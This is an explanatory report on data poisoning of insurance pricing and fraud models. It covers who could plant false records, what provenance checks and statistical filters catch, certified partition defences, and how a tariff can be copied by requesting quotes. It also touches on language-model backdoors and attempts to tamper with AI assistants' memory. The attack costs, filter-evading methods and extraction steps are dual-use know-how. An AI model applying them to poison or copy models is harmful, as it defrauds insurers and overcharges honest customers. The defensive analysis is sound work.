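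That could happen if the insurer fine-tunes the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection, such as the insurer's own closed claim files. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in fine-tuning in the full paper, so an insurer that does this has some reason for concern. But according to Anthropic, the main experiments used simple backdoors that triggered low-stakes behaviour. A backdoor that made a model recommend paying a false injury claim would have to produce a plausible judgement about a long file, and the number of false records needed for that may be far from 250.

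People also use "poisoning" for attacks that don't change the training data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a Microsoft analysis of links in 60 days of email traffic, which found 50 attempts by 31 companies to alter AI assistants' stored memory so that the assistants would favour their brands. A claimant who hid an instruction in a repair estimate would be attempting evasion rather than poisoning.

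### Who could get the records in?

Poisoning is easiest for an employee who can edit the training data. In the rating cell where fifty invented claim-free years lowered the premium from £480 to £400, the employee only has to add fifty rows to a table. An outsider has to buy fifty policies at £480 each, which costs £24,000. Even if all 200 genuine drivers in the cell belonged to the scheme, they would save only £16,000 a year in total, so the lower price would have to last 18 months for them to break even. Kühlem and colleagues also consider attacks comparatively easy for insiders with access to the models and data, and the risk from outsiders relatively low.

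A broker is somewhere in between. He submits applications all day, so a few more would not stand out, and he gets part of each premium back as commission. He also has a motive, because cheaper cover would bring him more sales and perhaps a bonus. Most importantly, he can ask for quotes before and after the insurer retrains its model to see whether the attack worked. Without such feedback, an attacker has to guess how many records to plant, and may build the trigger around a detail that the insurer's analysts discard before training, as happened with some cities and jobs in the health network.

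A single broker could plausibly supply the one record that misled the health model. Its low claims total would still need to look real, but a cooperative customer could arrange that without forging anything, by paying some medical bills herself instead of claiming for them. If many genuine customers fit the pattern, however, the broker would need far more records, and a sudden run of similar applications from one office would be easier to notice.

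A local branch has similar access, and its staff may handle both applications and claims. Staff who do both can enter a customer's details and influence the recorded cost of that customer's claims. Kühlem and colleagues note that a large insurer may have many branches and that altered data from one could be enough for an attack.

A data vendor can reach more records than any of them but usually controls less of each. A corrupted feed of vehicle details or telematics scores could alter thousands of records at once, but it would not change their claim costs or fraud labels. To plant a useful backdoor, someone at the vendor would have to know which fields the insurer uses and pick records whose outcomes already suited the plan. Accidental damage from a vendor's bad data seems more likely than a precise attack.

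If an outsider tried the motor fraud attack, the insurer would probably investigate the planted claims, because the trigger is worth planting only if the model already flags such claims as suspicious. Two hundred claims for harmless accidents with the same unusual details would have to pass those checks before the first large false claim could benefit. A ring of claimants and repairers would do better to copy the bank attacker, starting with small claims that already get through and slowly raising the amounts. The insurer's payouts on those claims would help fund the attack, but the ring would wait months to see the effect of each round.

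### A warning without an incident

An October 2025 article in the magazine of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, noted that there were no confirmed public cases of model poisoning in insurance, according to *AM Best Warns of Emerging AI Threat to Insurance Data Integrity* (2025). AM Best based its concern on controlled studies in other sectors and on insurers' dependence on outside data from telematics, credit bureaus and connected devices. Edin Imsirovic, a director at AM Best, said attackers could be organised criminals, insiders with privileged access or people who want to disrupt the industry for ideological reasons.

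The Royal Gazette's *Threat of AI ‘poisoning’ raises concerns for insurers* (2025) quotes him as calling poisoning "a hidden risk threatening insurance underwriting". He also said that a compromised model might keep running undetected while its errors accumulated. That is plausible, and it makes the lack of public cases weaker evidence of absence than it would be for ransomware, which a victim notices at once. An insurer that found planted records would also have little reason to publicise them, particularly if an employee had put them there. But the lack of public cases is also consistent with nobody having tried.

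## What do provenance checks catch, and what do they miss?

An employee who types fifty invented policies into a table can lower a premium by as much as a broker who submits fifty false applications, but the employee's records have no sender. An insurer that keeps provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and what people have done to it since, can find such records before a model learns from them. Kühlem and colleagues, who planted the false health and motor records, think keeping such records out matters more than any other defence.

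The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review this guidance. The guidance is general, but most of it applies to insurance records.

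### One repair bill

In the case of the young driver whose car another driver hit in March, her repairer logs in to the insurer's claims website and submits an invoice for £2,300. The website records which repairer's account sent the invoice and when it arrived.

The repairer's software also calculates a cryptographic hash, a short code that depends on every character of the invoice. If somebody changes £2,300 to £3,200, the invoice no longer matches its code, and finding a different invoice with the same code is practically impossible. But an employee who can edit the stored invoice may be able to replace the stored code too. So the software combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the repairer holds, to make a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but the employee can't make a valid signature for the altered invoice.

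Claims data also change for legitimate reasons. The handler might take £300 off the bill for an old scratch, and an analyst might later add 5% for inflation. The NSA recommends that each person sign their changes, and that the organisation store every change as a new entry in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. Finally, an analyst finalises the list of records for the next retraining, signs it and notes which model the insurer trained on it.

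| Part of the system | Entry for the repair bill | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source identity | Repairer 2207 | A sender the insurer has not approved |
| Time stamp | 14 March, 10:42 | A sudden batch, or a record that arrived after the deadline |
| Hash | Code for the £2,300 invoice | A later change to the file |
| Digital signature | Made with the repairer's key | A changed file with a new hash to match |
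| Log of transformations | £2,300, then £2,000 (handler), then £2,100 (analyst) | A change that nobody can explain |
| Versioned training set | Record 48,213 in the January list | Additions and deletions since January, and every model that used the bill |

### The employee and the broker

The employee's fifty invented policies have no valid signature from a customer or broker, so the system can reject them automatically. Deletions are harder to spot because the hash of every remaining record still matches. Erasing four of the 20 claims in the rating cell also lowered the premium to £400, and the insurer would notice the deletion only by comparing the records with the signed list or the ledger. The NSA advises checking the database's certificate before each training run, and stopping the run for a full audit if the check fails.

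An employee with permission to change records is a bigger problem. A fraud investigator who changes a label from "fraudulent" to "honest" signs the change with her own valid key. Her name in the log may deter her, but to catch the change, somebody has to read the log before the insurer retrains. The NSA describes a similar weakness at Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. Someone could make false edits just before a copy, too late for other editors to correct them, and one analysis found that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The NSA suggests freezing edits long enough for a review. An insurer that always takes its training data on 31 December could similarly freeze labels changed that month long enough to review them.

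The broker's applications pass the signature check, but the insurer can also check whether he is sending an unusual number. Suppose he normally sends 40 a month. Fifty extra in one month would stand out. Spread over a year, they would add only about four a month, which is less than the ordinary variation of about six either way. But if he usually sends five applications a year for young hatchback drivers in that postcode, a jump to 55 would still stand out. Counting by broker and rating cell together can therefore reveal a batch that counting by broker alone would miss. The batch may have an innocent explanation, such as a deal with a local college, so the insurer would have to ask.

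The NSA advises that slow changes in a model's performance more likely come from data drift, meaning gradual changes in the real world, while abrupt ones more likely come from an attack. This could mislead an insurer, because an attack can also be gradual. The simulated bank thief raised her amounts gradually, and a patient broker would do the same.

### Removing a suspect source

Once the insurer suspects the broker, it can remove his data using the records' lineage, which links each source to every model trained on its data. Suppose he supplied 60 of the 250 policy-years in the cell, 50 of them invented, and his ten genuine customers made one claim. The insurer can't tell the genuine records from the invented ones, so it removes all 60. That leaves 19 claims in 190 policy-years, a frequency of 0.10, and the premium returns to £480.

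The result won't usually be this exact. If the ten genuine customers had made three of the cell's 20 claims, removing them would leave 17 claims in 190 policy-years and a premium of about £438, which is still too low. The insurer could correct this by verifying some of the broker's customers individually and putting them back. With a boosted-tree model, it would also have to retrain almost from scratch, because the later trees depend on the earlier ones, so an analyst can't simply subtract one record's effect.

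Removal works less well for a fraud model, because a poisoned model also affects which claims the insurer investigates. In the neck-injury example, where a ring added 250 harmless claims a year to 1,000 ordinary ones, the insurer missed 92 of the 100 frauds in the third year. Removing all of the ring's claims would raise that year's recorded fraud rate only from 0.64% to 0.8%, when the true rate was 10%, because the 92 missed frauds came from other claimants and would still be wrongly labelled. The insurer would have to find the claims that the poisoned model let through and investigate a sample of them again to correct those labels.

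### A genuine source with a false story

A valid signature shows who sent a record, or at least whose key the sender used. It doesn't show that the record is true.

A provenance check can miss a false entry in an official register, as a funeral insurance fraud in South Africa shows. According to ITWeb's *Veritas thwarts R100m in fraudulent insurance claims*, a woman had died in Mozambique several years earlier, and a funeral parlour representative registered her death again in South Africa. An informant said he had paid the representative 5,000 rand to do it. People who said they were relatives then claimed 50,000 rand from each of four insurers within about a week. The death was in the official register, so an insurer that checked only where the information came from would have found nothing wrong.

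A comparison of claims across insurers exposed the fraud. Veritas, a shared checking system, linked the four claims through the dead woman, the dates, and a doctor and funeral parlour connected with 25 other claims. This account comes from XTND, which runs Veritas and so is hardly neutral, though it says three people confessed. Source identity was still useful, because Veritas needed a record of which doctor and parlour were behind each claim.

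A policyholder's false statement is harder to catch. Suppose a real customer proves her identity and states that she keeps her car in a garage overnight, although she parks it on the street. In the tariff from the first example, this lowers her premium from £720 to £648. She did make the statement and nobody altered it, so every provenance check passes. If many customers did this, the model would gradually learn that a garage makes little difference, and drivers who really use one would lose part of their discount. The signed record would still make it hard for her to deny the statement later.

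Lies like hers are common. British insurers prevented £1.8 billion of fraudulent applications in 2025, according to trade association figures in LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. In the Netherlands, 69% of the fraud that insurers confirmed in 2025 happened when someone applied for cover, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Bijna 10.000 keer verzekeringsfraude ontdekt*, though that count excludes health insurance and undetected fraud. Exaggerating real losses was the most common type of claims fraud in the British figures, with 26,900 of 93,900 detected cases. One in eight people admit to having done it, according to Admiral's *The White Lie Effect*.

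Provenance checks can catch some false applications because the sender is false too. The British insurer Aviva detected more than 105,000 fraudulent applications in 2025, and LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025* reports that a growing share of this activity involved ghost broking, where fraudsters sell invalid or manipulated policies, often to young drivers on social media. Aviva (2026) drew its figures from its own claims and underwriting data. A ghost broker who fills in dozens of forms under different names may use the same phone or bank card for all of them, so a check on source identity has a good chance of finding the broker.

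In a staged accident, two drivers might crash on purpose. The damage is real and the repairer's invoice and photographs are accurate, so the only false part of the claim is that the crash was an accident. The trade association's count of contrived incidents and losses rose by 30% in 2025 to about 5,600, although that category covers more than car crashes. Aviva reports that motor fraudsters are increasingly turning from staged collisions to exaggerated claims.

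An insurer can look for staged accidents by checking for connections between the people involved. According to the insurer Zurich, when one of its handlers enters a claim, software from Quantexa picks out the people, addresses, businesses and solicitors, and shows the handler other claims or warnings connected with them. In *How Zurich is detecting 20% more claims fraud*, Hughes (2026) reports a 20% rise in motor and casualty fraud detection after Zurich introduced the software. This before-and-after figure can't separate the software's effect from a change in the amount of fraud.

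A telematics device can sign its readings with a key stored inside it, which stops anyone from altering them on the way to the insurer. But someone who controls the device's software can make it sign invented readings. The insurer can ask the device for a hash of its software and compare it with the approved version's. That would catch modified software but not a driver who moves an unmodified device to her mother's car. To catch her, the insurer would need an independent reading, such as the mileage at the car's annual inspection. Since telematics made little difference to most prices in EIOPA's survey, few drivers would gain much from cheating. Theft of a vendor's master key would matter more, because the thief could sign false readings for every car with that vendor's device.

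### Photographs with a signed history

A content credential is the equivalent, for photographs, of the signed repair bill. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes an open standard for them. A camera or app that supports the standard calculates a hash of the picture, adds details such as the time and device, signs the package and attaches it to the file. If the claimant crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a signed entry for the crop. An insurer can then check whether the picture has changed since the last signature and see which edits the software recorded.

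The credential is part of the file's metadata and is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't carry it over, and some messaging services remove metadata when a customer sends a photograph. Honest customers will often send pictures without credentials, so the insurer can't treat a missing credential as a sign of fraud. A fraudster can also use a screenshot to remove a credential that identifies a picture as AI-generated.

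Even an intact credential proves fairly little about a claim. The NSA guidance quotes a warning that this metadata alone can't establish whether content is "true". A claimant could photograph an AI-generated picture of a dented door on a good screen, and the camera would correctly sign the result as its own photograph.

*Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a note by the law firm Debevoise, suggests that insurers ask for original (native) files or for paper documents by post. It also suggests asking for several photographs from different angles with an object in view for scale, using software that detects AI-generated images, and holding a live video call in which the adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. The call is a stronger check than a credential because the adjuster chooses what to look at, although the cars in a staged accident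 would pass it.

Insurers already receive manipulated evidence. A Dutch policyholder claimed for a stained carpet, and the insurer found that an AI tool had produced the stain in the photograph. Admiral has received AI-altered pictures of damaged watches. An analysis by Zurich and Quantexa found that criminals had used generative AI to fabricate supporting evidence in one in five fake claims, according to TechRadar's *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud*.

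TechRadar does not explain how Zurich counted those claims. Zurich UK detected 4,359 fraudulent claims worth £109.3 million between September 2025 and 30 September 2026, and Simms (2026), in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*, gives the breakdown:

| Type of claim | Fraudulent claims detected | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty (injury and liability) | 2,380 | £61.6 million |
| Motor | 1,027 | £28.1 million |
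| Property | 951 | £19.6 million |

(The three counts add up to one fewer than the published total.) If the one-in-five figure applies to all of these claims, Zurich found about 870 with AI-generated evidence. But the analysis may have covered only some of them, and "evidence" could mean anything from an entirely invented accident scene to one altered invoice. The figure also excludes the fakes that Zurich missed, which could enter its training data as honest claims.

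### What can a data vendor attest?

An insurer can't question the people behind every record it buys, so it relies on the vendor's assurances. The NSA recommends that buyers strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the vendor's systems contain no known compromised data, but such a certificate doesn't cover compromises the vendor hasn't found. A telematics vendor can attest when it collected a trip's data, which device sent it, and that the file hasn't changed since, but it usually can't confirm who was driving.

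A certificate would not prevent an honest mistake either. The NSA gives the example of a supplier that switches a field from miles to kilometres. A driver who covers 8,000 miles a year would appear in the data with about 12,900, and a model trained on miles would price her as if she drove that many miles. The file would still have the right signature and a matching hash, so the insurer would need a plausibility check, such as an alert when average mileage rises by 60% in a month.

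Hashes help more when a dataset contains links rather than the data themselves. Suppose an insurer buys a list of web addresses for 100,000 photographs of damaged cars. If some of the websites have since closed, anyone can buy their addresses and put different pictures there. The NSA calls this split-view poisoning, and reports that buying enough control of some large public image collections to poison them costs about $1,000, or as little as $60. A vendor can prevent this by listing a hash of each original photograph, so the insurer can discard any picture that doesn't match.

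An insurer that buys in a language model has even less to inspect. According to the guidance, the developer should give assurances about its data sources and certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. But the guidance also describes filtering malicious data out of such huge collections as still an active area of research and a "best-effort endeavor".

### How much poisoning would these checks prevent?

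The NSA guidance doesn't estimate how much poisoning provenance checks prevent. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, lists a 2017 paper on provenance as a defence, *Mitigating poisoning attacks on machine learning models: A data provenance based approach*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues. The figures from Zurich, Aviva and XTND count detected frauds, so they don't show how much poisoning the checks prevent at insurers. To measure this, someone would have to plant known false records in insurance data, train models with and without the checks, and compare the predictions.

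The benefit of provenance checks probably depends mostly on who the attacker is, judging by how the known attacks work. The checks would make it much harder for an employee to add or delete records without permission. The motor fraud attack needed at least 200 copies of a false claim in most cases, and a fraud ring would struggle to find enough separate people and repairers to submit them without repeating names. The health attack needed only one record. If a cooperative customer produced it by paying some of her own medical bills, every document would be genuine and there would be no batch of records to notice.

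The simulated bank thief would also have passed a check on the sender, because she sent her payments from the customers' own computers. To catch her, a bank or insurer has to look for unusual values in the data with statistical filtering.

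## Can data cleaning and robust training remove the effect of false records?

Statistical filtering removes records that look wrong, or gives them less weight, when a model is trained. It works only if false records look different from real ones. In insurance, the most unusual records are often genuine large claims, while an invented year without a claim looks like most real records.

### Trimming the records that fit worst

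In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues attacked models that predict a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin, the interest rate on a loan and the sale price of a house. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, and false records made up between 4% and 20% of the training data. Their strongest attacks usually adjusted both the outcome in each false record and the details used to predict it.

In the worst case, the mean squared error rose by a factor of 155.7. This measure squares each error, so a typical error grew about twelvefold. When a fifth of the warfarin data was false, the doses predicted by one type of model changed by at least 139% for half the patients.

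Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM. The analyst tells it how many records to treat as false, and it then works as follows:

1. Set aside that many records at random and fit the model to the rest.
2. Measure the model's error on every record, including those set aside.
3. Set aside the records with the largest errors instead, and fit the model to the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model's error stops changing.

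Suppose an insurer has four genuine repair bills of £390, £400, £400 and £410, and a false one of £2,000. The model is an average, and TRIM must set aside one bill. If it starts by setting aside the £390 bill, the average of the rest is about £803. The £2,000 bill is furthest from that average, so TRIM sets it aside instead and gets a new average of £400. The £2,000 bill is still the furthest away, so TRIM stops.

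In the experiments, TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that the best choice of records to keep would limit the increase in error to about 25%, with at most one false record for every five genuine ones. But TRIM doesn't always find that choice, and because the limit applies to average error, it wouldn't stop a targeted attack.

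TRIM also needs to know how many records are false. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) showed that an underestimate leaves false records in the data, while an overestimate removes genuine ones. The paper's version, iTrim, tries several guesses and stops when removing more records barely reduces the error on the training data. In the paper's warfarin test, 2% false records raised the typical model's average error from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim reduced it to 8.51. Across 26 datasets, iTrim consistently did better than TRIM did when given a guess of 14%.

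Huber regression, an older method that gives large errors less influence, did well in the same warfarin test even without added protection, with its error rising only from 8.40 to 8.46. But against Jagielski and colleagues' attack on a house-price model, it had more than three times the mean squared error of an undefended model. A defence that works against one attack may therefore be worse than no defence against another.

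### What trimming does to insurance claims

Suppose 1,000 policies include ten with genuine claims of £20,000 each, so the average cost is £200 per policy. A model that predicts £200 for everyone is wrong by £200 on a policy without a claim and by £19,800 on a policy with one. If the analyst tells TRIM to remove five records, it removes five of the ten policies with claims, because they have the largest errors, and the average falls to about £100. The insurer would then collect about half the money it needs to pay claims.

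iTrim would do even worse here. The error on the training data keeps falling sharply until all ten claims are gone, so iTrim would remove them all and predict a cost of zero.

Now suppose a broker adds fifty invented policies without claims. The average falls from £200 to £190. Each invented policy is only £190 away from the prediction, so TRIM keeps all fifty and removes genuine claims instead. In this example, the defence loses the insurer about ten times as much money as the attack does. Adding rating factors to the model would make little difference, because even most high-risk drivers make no claim in a given year.

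An insurer can limit the influence of large claims without leaving their cost out of its prices. It could fit its multipliers to the first £5,000 of each claim and spread the £150,000 above that limit evenly over the 1,000 policies, at £150 each. The average would still be £200 per policy, and a false £20,000 claim would have much less effect on any one multiplier. This would not reduce the effect of the invented claim-free policies. Trimming is better suited to fields where huge values are rarely genuine, such as annual mileage.

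### Attacks that pass the filters

Many defences rely on the assumption that poisoned data differs from clean data, which *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) calls a core tenet of the field. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested this assumption on linear classifiers with five filters. Some removed records far from the average of their class or from their nearest neighbours, and one removed records that the model fitted badly. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of records in each class.

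Existing attacks failed against these data-cleaning filters, but attacks designed with the filters in mind succeeded. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam detector trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 29%.

The attacks worked partly because the false records were close together. If a broker submits fifty similar applications, each has 49 near neighbours, so a filter that searches for isolated records won't flag them. The poisoned model could also fit the false records well, which makes methods that look for large errors less effective.

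These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which an insurance customer would not. Their only aim was to raise the overall error. The study suggests that filters catch careless attackers, but that an insurer shouldn't rely on filters to stop someone who knows how they work.

Filters also remove useful data. Kühlem and colleagues trained on motor insurance data containing about 740 frauds. Discarding the strangest 5% of those frauds would remove about 37, possibly including the kinds the insurer has seen least often.

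Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation, which limits how far a model's parameters can adapt to the data, can make a model easier to poison. A flexible model may be able to fit a few false records without changing its other predictions much, while a rigid one has to compromise between the false records and the real ones. Müller and colleagues similarly found that an older attack hardly affected a neural network when poisoned records made up 10% of the training data. But a backdoor also works by making a model fit a few false records while leaving its other predictions largely unchanged, so choosing a flexible model isn't a sufficient defence for an insurer.

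### Splitting the data among many models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that doesn't require anyone to recognise a false record. An insurer would use a hash of each training record's contents to assign it to one of, say, 250 parts, then train a separate model on each part. When a claim arrives, each model votes "fraud" or "honest", and the majority decides. Adding a record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote, however well the attacker designs the record.

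Suppose the models vote 160 to 90 that a claim is fraudulent. Each added record can change at most one vote, which narrows the gap by two, so after 34 added records the vote is at worst 126 to 124, still for fraud. A 35th could produce a tie, and the insurer might have a rule that ties count as honest. Deleting a record counts the same as adding one. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part, so the result is safe against 17 altered records. This is a certified defence, meaning it comes with a proof that no attack up to a certain size can change the result.

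Identical copies of a record all go into the same part, so the 200 copies in the motor fraud attack could change only one vote. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on unpoisoned data.

The drawback is that each model sees very little data. Dividing the 12,335 motor fraud training records gives:

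| Number of models | Records per model | Frauds per model | Added records that a unanimous vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,234 | 74 | 4 |
| 50 | 247 | 15 | 24 |
| 250 | 49 | 3 | 124 |

With 250 models, about 13 would probably get no frauds in their training data and so would never learn to vote "fraud". Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the combined vote was right for 70% of test images with 50 models but only 56% with 250. Adding models also weakened the typical guarantee. At least half the images were certain to stay correctly classified after nine records were added or deleted with 50 models, but after only five with 250. The combined vote of 1,200 models was still 96% accurate on handwritten digits, which are easier to classify.

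The loss is much smaller if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the descriptions and needs only its own share of the labels. On the same photographs, 250 models trained this way were 90% accurate, and half the test images were safe against 124 changed labels. This method could suit an insurer worried about an investigator who relabels fraudulent claims as honest. It wouldn't protect against a ring that files new claims, because the ring also writes the descriptions.

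The guarantee covers every possible attack that adds 34 records. An ordinary model in the motor fraud experiment usually withstood nearly 200 copies, but that result covers only the attacks the researchers tried, so it doesn't show that the guarantee is weak.

### Do the guarantees work for trees and predicted costs?

The proof works for any type of model that always gives the same result when trained on the same data, so the 250 models could be gradient-boosted trees. But they would need different settings from those used by Kühlem and colleagues, who required at least 170 records in each leaf of their fraud model. With that minimum, a tree trained on 49 records could not split the records even once, so it would give every claim the same score.

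An ordinary random forest doesn't offer this guarantee. It usually trains each tree on a random sample of the data, so a false record typically reaches nearly two-thirds of the trees. The random forest that best resisted the simulated bank thief had no proven guarantee, and a different attack might have worked better.

Predicted costs can't be combined by counting votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use the median instead, which is the middle value when the predictions are in order. Suppose an insurer trains 25 models on separate parts of the health data, and 20 of them predict at least 25,000 for the accountant in York. To bring the median, the 13th value, below 25,000, the attacker would have to push eight of those 20 predictions below it, so she would need at least eight false records. One record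 was enough to halve the prediction of a single model trained on all the data.

Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions with 1% of the training data corrupted, and up to 30% with 4% corrupted. They obtained stronger guarantees partly by measuring how many changes are needed to affect each model, instead of assuming that one change can completely alter its prediction. Unlike TRIM's limit on average error, their guarantees apply to individual predictions.

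The median works poorly for rare claims, though. If an insurer divides the 1,000 policies with ten claims among 25 models, at most ten models have a claim in their training data. At least 15 predict a cost of zero, so the median is zero. With five models, each trains on 200 policies with about two claims, and the median is probably close to the correct £200. But the guarantee then covers at most two false records. The method seems more promising for estimating the final cost of a reported claim, because nearly every record has a cost above zero.

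Other researchers have tried to reduce the drawbacks of splitting the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record to train several models, in a fixed pattern. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe this as a slight improvement. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, splitting the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn as much as possible from few records. An insurer with little fraud data would then benefit more from a model that learns well from 49 records than from a better way of dividing the data.

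### Cheaper controls

Removing duplicates would stop the motor fraud attack, and it loses very little genuine data when records are detailed. The motor dataset had no genuine duplicates among more than 15,000 claims. But it could do serious damage in a simple pricing table, where the rating cell with 200 policy-years and 20 claims might contain 180 identical rows without a claim. Removing duplicates would reduce those rows to one and make the drivers look far more likely to claim than they are. To prevent this, the insurer has to include the policy number in the comparison, but then fifty invented policies with different numbers also pass.

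Minimum leaf sizes have some experimental support, although the experiment on the fraud model also changed several other settings. Kühlem and colleagues also suggest removing details that an attacker can easily control and that add little to the model's accuracy. They didn't test this as a defence, but their most successful motor attack became much weaker when they changed the rare make of car in the trigger. Grouping rare makes under "other" might therefore help, but would make prices less precise for owners of those cars.

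An insurer could also cap the weight of any one source. For the broker whose 60 policy-years in the rating cell include 50 invented ones, a cap of 10% of the cell's total weight gives an estimated frequency of about 0.092 and a premium of £447 instead of £400.

The cap has to apply to each cell, because a small share of the whole dataset can be enough for an attack. Müller and colleagues note that 59 contributors supplied the warfarin data, an average of 1.7% each, which is close to the 2% of records that were false in their test. A cap would underweight an honest broker who specialises in young drivers, and a dishonest broker could evade it by spreading applications over several offices. Neither Müller and colleagues nor Kühlem and colleagues tested a cap, so the case for it rests mainly on arithmetic.

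### Comparing prices before release

Before releasing a retrained model, an insurer can run the old and new versions on the same customers and compare the results by segment. In a portfolio of 100,000 drivers who pay £480 on average, the fifty invented policies lower total premiums by only £16,000, or 0.03%, but they lower premiums in the affected cell by 17%.

A simple alarm for large changes would go off too often. If the insurer based each year's prices only on that year's claims, chance alone would change the claim count by at least a fifth in more than half of all cells this size. Checking the new records behind a change is more useful. Fifty genuine policy-years in this cell would produce five claims on average, and the chance of no claims is less than one in a hundred. The broker could avoid suspicion by including two claims, since a count that low would occur by chance about one time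 in eight. But the premium would then fall only to £432, so the check would still reduce the damage.

For fraud models, the insurer can look for types of claim that the old model flagged and the new one doesn't. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) compares a random forest's accuracy on insurance claims before and after simulated poisoning. Accuracy across all claims is less useful for spotting a backdoor. In Kühlem and colleagues' motor experiment, the fraud models caught the same share of test frauds after the researchers added 1,000 false claims as before.

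Existing customers, like a test set, may not include anyone who matches a backdoor's trigger, so the insurer could also run both the old and retrained models on the new training records. In the health data, the predictions for most new records would probably differ by about 2,200, the model's typical error. The difference for the accountant in York would be far larger and should put her near the top of the list. Kühlem and colleagues didn't try this check, and it would fail if the old model already contained the same backdoor.

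If the comparison turns up something suspicious after release, the insurer can go back to the previous model, provided it has kept that model and its lineage records. It can test the rollback in advance by checking that the restored model returns the old premiums for a fixed set of quotes. However, the old prices may be out of date. If claims costs have risen by 10% since the previous version, the expected cost in the rating cell is £440 instead of £400, and the insurer loses £40 on every policy it sells at the old price. It could add 10% to the claims part of every premium while it investigates. Rollback won't change the price of policies already sold or correct the labels of claims that a poisoned fraud model let through.

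## How can a pricing or fraud model be copied by querying it?

An attacker can copy a pricing model by requesting quotes, and may need very few if the tariff is simple. Provenance checks, filters and rollbacks don't prevent this because they protect the training data, which the attacker never touches.

### A tariff in 21 quotes

Suppose a tariff sets premiums using ten age bands, eight postcode areas and five kinds of overnight parking, which make 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 combinations. If the tariff only multiplies, the insurer can calculate all 400 prices from 21 numbers. These are a base premium for one reference driver and a multiplier for each level that differs from that driver's, with nine for age, seven for postcode and four for parking.

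To copy them, the attacker asks for a quote for the reference driver and then changes one answer at a time:

| Quote | Answer changed | Premium | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (reference driver) | £400 | 1 |
| 2 | Under 25 | £600 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Postcode with many thefts | £480 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Garage overnight | £360 | 0.9 |

Seventeen more quotes give her the other multipliers, and she can calculate the remaining 379 prices herself. For a young driver in the high-theft postcode who has a garage, she gets £400 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.9 = £648, the price the insurer would charge.

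Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log(premium) = log(base) + log(age multiplier) + log(postcode multiplier) + log(parking multiplier)

Each quote is then a linear equation, and 21 equations are enough to find 21 unknowns as long as no equation follows from the others. (Quotes for young drivers alone would not be enough, because they can't separate the young driver's multiplier from the base premium.) The number of quotes needed therefore grows with the number of levels, not the number of combinations. A tariff with thirty factors of ten levels each has 10³⁰ combinations but only 271 unknowns.

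### What makes a real tariff harder to copy?

Interactions between rating factors are the main obstacle to copying a pricing model. If young drivers are an especially bad risk in certain cities, the insurer may give each of the 80 pairings of age and postcode its own price level, and copying the model then takes 84 quotes. If parking also interacts with both, it takes all 400 quotes. Gradient-boosted trees can create interactions between any factors, so the attacker doesn't know in advance how many quotes she needs. She can test her copy by predicting a few prices and then requesting those quotes.

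Rounding matters less. If the insurer rounds to the nearest pound, quotes of £400 and £600 could mean a true multiplier between about 1.497 and 1.503. The errors add up over several factors, and the £648 could be wrong by nearly £4. A minimum premium hides more, since with a £250 minimum, drivers with calculated prices of £150 and £234 get the same quote. Starting from a reference driver who pays several thousand pounds largely solves both problems, because a rounding error of up to 50p is a tiny share of such a premium and few quotes will hit the minimum.

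If an insurer changes its prices often, the attacker's data will mix quotes from different tariffs. If the base premium rises by 3% halfway through, she can detect this by repeating the reference quote and correct for it, but she could easily miss a change to one multiplier. Prices may be fairly steady over short periods. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, collected 7,680 quotes from an Italian comparison site in two weeks of January 2024, and sent some identical queries twice. In 98% of these pairs, the cheapest prices were within €5 of each other.

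The 7,680 profiles covered every combination of ten details, such as age, city and car. A purely multiplicative tariff with the same levels would have only 17 free parameters. But insurers declined to quote for many of these drivers. One product appeared for all 7,680 profiles and another for just 177. An attacker can't measure a multiplier if she gets no quote, though she can learn something from the refusals about which customers the insurer wants. One company quoted for almost every profile in the worst claims class tested and for no others.

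### Copying a score, a tree or a bare yes or no

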